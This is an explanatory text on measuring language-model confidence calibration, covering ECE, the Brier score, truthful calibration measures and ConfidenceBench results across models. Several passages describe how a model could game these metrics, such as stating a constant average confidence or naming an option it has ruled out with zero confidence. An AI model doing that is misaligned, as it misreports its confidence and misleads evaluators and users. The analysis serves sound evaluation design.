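A constant confidence passes a calibration test only if it matches the model's accuracy on that test, so a model that always outputs 0.8 would fail on harder questions. Checking smaller groups makes this harder, since the confidence must match the model's accuracy in each group. But a model can always pass by outputting its average accuracy on the smallest group that the evaluator checks.

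Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. The chance of a right answer was spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The table compares four ways of assigning confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Confidence assigned to each answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
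|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's chance of a right answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 0 at random, with the question's chance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

By ECE, always stating 0.5 is as good as knowing which answers are right. The Brier score and AUROC both separate the two.

Xia and colleagues also object to the second row, because that confidence depends only on the question and ignores the answer. Their objection is right if the user wants to choose among several answers to one question. But they go too far in calling such a confidence uninformative, because a user who asks many questions and gets one answer to each would learn which answers to check. The Brier score of 0.17 is the best achievable without seeing the answers, since the average of q(1 − q) for chances q spread evenly from 0 to 1 is one sixth.

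The objection applies to real methods. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of obtaining confidence, including asking the model to state it, on 11 language models. Most methods gave stable values when the wording of the prompt or the answer changed but its meaning didn't, but they were poor at giving different values to answers with different meanings.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score by stating anything other than what it believes. For the Brier score this follows from the same formula as in the multicalibration repair, with the model's belief in place of the accuracy. If a model believes that its answer has a chance q of being right and states p, it expects a squared error of

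q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is smallest when p = q. The average absolute error, by contrast, isn't proper. When q = 0.8, the expected absolute error is 0.32 at p = 0.8 but only 0.20 at p = 1, so this metric rewards exaggeration. The same exaggeration raises the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20.

A proper score rewards a model for stating its beliefs honestly, but it also penalizes false beliefs. If the true chance is a, a sincere model that believes and states q has an expected Brier score (q − a)² worse than if it had stated a. A dishonest model that knows a but states q gets the same expected score. A bad Brier score is therefore no more evidence of lying than a bad ECE is. A scoring rule can influence what a model states only if someone trains the model on the score, selects models by it or tells the model about it.

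### Calibration measures that reward untrue reports

A calibration measure is truthful if outputting the true probabilities gives the lowest measured error on average. ECE is not truthful on a finite sample. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) gives an example with n questions whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. A model that outputs these exact probabilities never repeats a value, so if every value has its own bin, the measured error is the average of |y − p|, which is about 0.33 however large n is. If the model output 0.5 every time, the error would be about 0.33/√n, or 0.03 for 100 questions. With ten equal-width bins, the error from outputting the true probabilities for 100 questions would fall to about 0.10, still three times the error from always outputting 0.5.

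Each extra bin a model uses adds noise to its ECE, so a developer who selects models by ECE will tend to favor those that state only a few confidence values, as most language models already do.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) studied the problem systematically for forecasters who make one prediction after another. It calls a measure (α, β)-truthful if truthful forecasts get an error of at most α times the lowest achievable error, plus β. No existing measure met all of its criteria, and the distance from calibration was among those with a large gap between the truthful and lowest achievable errors. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) also defines weaker versions of truthfulness for independent outcomes. These results matter less for an ordinary benchmark, where a model answers each question separately and can't adjust later confidences to offset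 earlier mistakes, although training can still shift all of its confidences at once.

In 2025, *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) stated that no known measure was truthful and proposed one that is, for outcomes with two possible values. The expected error of such a measure splits into a squared bias and a sampling variance. A simple sum over bins shows why this can help. If answer i has true chance qᵢ and the answers are independent, then the expected value of

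Σ ( sum of yᵢ − pᵢ in bin b )², summed over the bins b,

is

Σ ( sum of qᵢ − pᵢ in bin b )² + Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

The last sum runs over all the answers, so it doesn't depend on how the stated confidences distribute them among the bins. The first part is zero for truthful reports, which is its minimum. Squared ECE instead divides each bin's squared sum by the number of answers in the bin, so the noise grows with the number of bins in use.

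Even under a truthful measure, a model that always states its average chance of being correct ties with one that states every chance exactly, because both make the first part zero. Any pure measure of calibration has to allow this tie, since both models are calibrated.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* shows that a truthful measure for two outcomes stops being truthful when the model also chooses the answer and an evaluator applies the measure to the reported confidence. The problem shows up in the noise term q(1 − q), which depends on which answer the model picks. The Brier score has the same problem. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to each of options A and B, and zero to C and D. Answering A with confidence 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, while answering C with confidence 0 gives a squared error of zero.

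Publishing accuracy next to the Brier score would expose a model that improved its score by naming an option it had ruled out. Another remedy is to ask for a probability for every option, as Michael and colleagues did, and add up the squared errors over all of them. The model then gains nothing by naming an option it has ruled out.

### The Brier score in ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score as its main metric because the score is proper and needs no bins. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote the 200 multiple-choice questions and keep them private. The questions fall into four groups of 50: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known texts, and facts that a model can't know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. A volunteer also answered them all, with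 internet access and one minute per question.

The table shows ten of the models and the volunteer. The last column gives a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. This is the Brier score for someone who states a as their confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE, ten bins | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
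| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
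| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The Brier score and ECE rank some models differently. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a worse ECE. The ECE ranking means little among the top scorers because, with 200 questions and ten bins, even a calibrated model with a Brier score near 0.10 would have an expected ECE of up to about 0.057, which is close to the values for the volunteer, GPT-5 Standard and Claude Opus 4.6.

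Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score for different reasons. Gemini gets more questions right, which lowers its score whatever confidence it states. Claude's stated confidence lowers its score more, by 44% compared with giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, against 28% for Gemini. Claude also has a lower (better) SmoothECE, 0.059 compared with Gemini's 0.115.

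ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five models did worse than a "calibrated-random baseline" of 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. But that baseline is hard to beat for the wrong reason. Someone who is right a quarter of the time and knows it has a lower Brier score than someone who is right two thirds of the time and knows it, because 0.25 × 0.75 is less than 0.67 × 0.33. Claude Opus 4.1 falls short of the baseline but still does better than it would by always stating its own accuracy. Of the five, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is far worse by that comparison.

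Strong models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they often stated 25% but were right much more than a quarter of the time. The prompt asked models to write 25 when they were guessing, so a model that believed it was guessing and wrote 25 was sincere, even though its guesses were better than chance. Flash-Lite was also slightly underconfident on these questions but severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall, so pooling the question types would hide part of its error.

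### The Brier score on groups of unequal difficulty

The strongest argument for using the Brier score alone is that it avoids most of the problems of measuring calibration in groups. It needs no bins, isn't affected by ties, and has no upward bias in small groups, since the expected score is the same for 100 answers as for 10,000. The pooled score is the average of the group scores, weighted by size. The score gives no special reward for stating the same confidence on every answer.

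But the score mixes calibration with difficulty. Let a be the overall accuracy in a group, a(p) the accuracy at confidence p, and w(p) the share of answers there. Then

Brier score = a(1 − a) − Σ w(p)·(a(p) − a)² + Σ w(p)·(a(p) − p)².

Of the three terms, only the third measures calibration error. The first depends only on accuracy and is largest when the model is right half the time. The second measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and better separation lowers the score.

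Suppose a model always states 0.80 confidence on an easy topic, where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.60 on a hard topic, where it is right 60% of the time. It is 15 points underconfident on the easy topic and perfectly calibrated on the hard one. But its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.07 on the easy topic and 0.24 on the hard one, so anyone who judged calibration by comparing these scores would wrongly conclude that the model is worse calibrated on the hard topic.

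Subtracting a(1 − a) from each score fixes this example, but the result still combines calibration error with how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model might state 1.0 for the half of the medical answers that were right 96% of the time and 0.64 for the half that were right 44% of the time. It is overconfident by 12 points on average. Its Brier score is 0.163, well below the 0.21 of a calibrated model that always states 0.7, because its good separation outweighs its calibration error.

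Detecting miscalibration with the Brier score also takes many answers. If a model always states 0.8 and is right 70% of the time, the ten-point gap adds only 0.01 to its score, while the squared errors of individual answers have a standard deviation of about 0.27. An evaluator would need roughly 6,000 answers to detect that increase, even if they already knew what the score would be without the gap. They could detect the same gap from the average residual with fewer than 200 answers.
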